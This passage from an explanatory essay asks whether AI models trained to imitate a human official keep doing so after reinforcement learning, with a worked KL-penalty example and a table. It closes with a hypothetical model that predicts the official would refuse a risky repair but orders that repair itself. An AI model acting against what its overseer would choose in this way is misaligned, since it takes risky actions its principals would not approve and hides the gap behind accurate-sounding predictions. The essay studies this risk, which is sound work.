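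Developers are working, for other reasons, on AI systems that keep learning after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that a more modest form of this learning, based on better notes and longer memory, will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

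Notes would suit the town fairly well, because the official keeps notes too and could read the imitator's. But a model may use notes differently from a person. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes one model that kept finding ways to mention an irrelevant note about an apple. A more general solution might make an AI far better at learning about barriers without making it learn the way the official would.

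### After reinforcement learning

The leading language models are no longer trained only to imitate. After training them to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a correct answer or a working program. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore doesn't apply to the finished models.

Developers move beyond imitation largely to make models more capable. The AI researcher Wei explains in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation is useful until a model can make reasonable attempts of its own. After that, developers generally avoid imitation, because a model has different strengths from people and uses them best by learning from its own attempts. The model therefore improves by departing from human behavior wherever another method works better.

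How far it moves depends on the training. Instead of setting a fixed KL budget, developers can subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the trained model to the original predictor. If *q*(*a*) is the predictor's probability for action *a* and *r*(*a*) is the reward, the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;q(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the official's imitator gives a probability of 0.99 to the slow embankment repair and 0.01 to the quick one, which uses the untested concrete. The engineers then add a reward that is 1 point higher for the quick repair.

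| Strength of the penalty (β) | Probability of the quick repair after training |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

With a strong penalty, the system still decides much as she would but gains little from the extra training, while with a weak one it nearly always chooses the repair she would almost never have chosen. The engineers can't tell how much the system has changed from the size of the penalty alone, because the result also depends on the rewards. They would have to test the imitator against the official again after the extra training, including on decisions that the reward didn't directly concern.

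A model can keep its ability to imitate people when asked, and the survey experiments with chat models relied on this. But a model that can predict what the official would do won't necessarily act on that prediction. After training on results, it might correctly answer that she would refuse the quick repair, yet order that repair itself when put in charge of the work.
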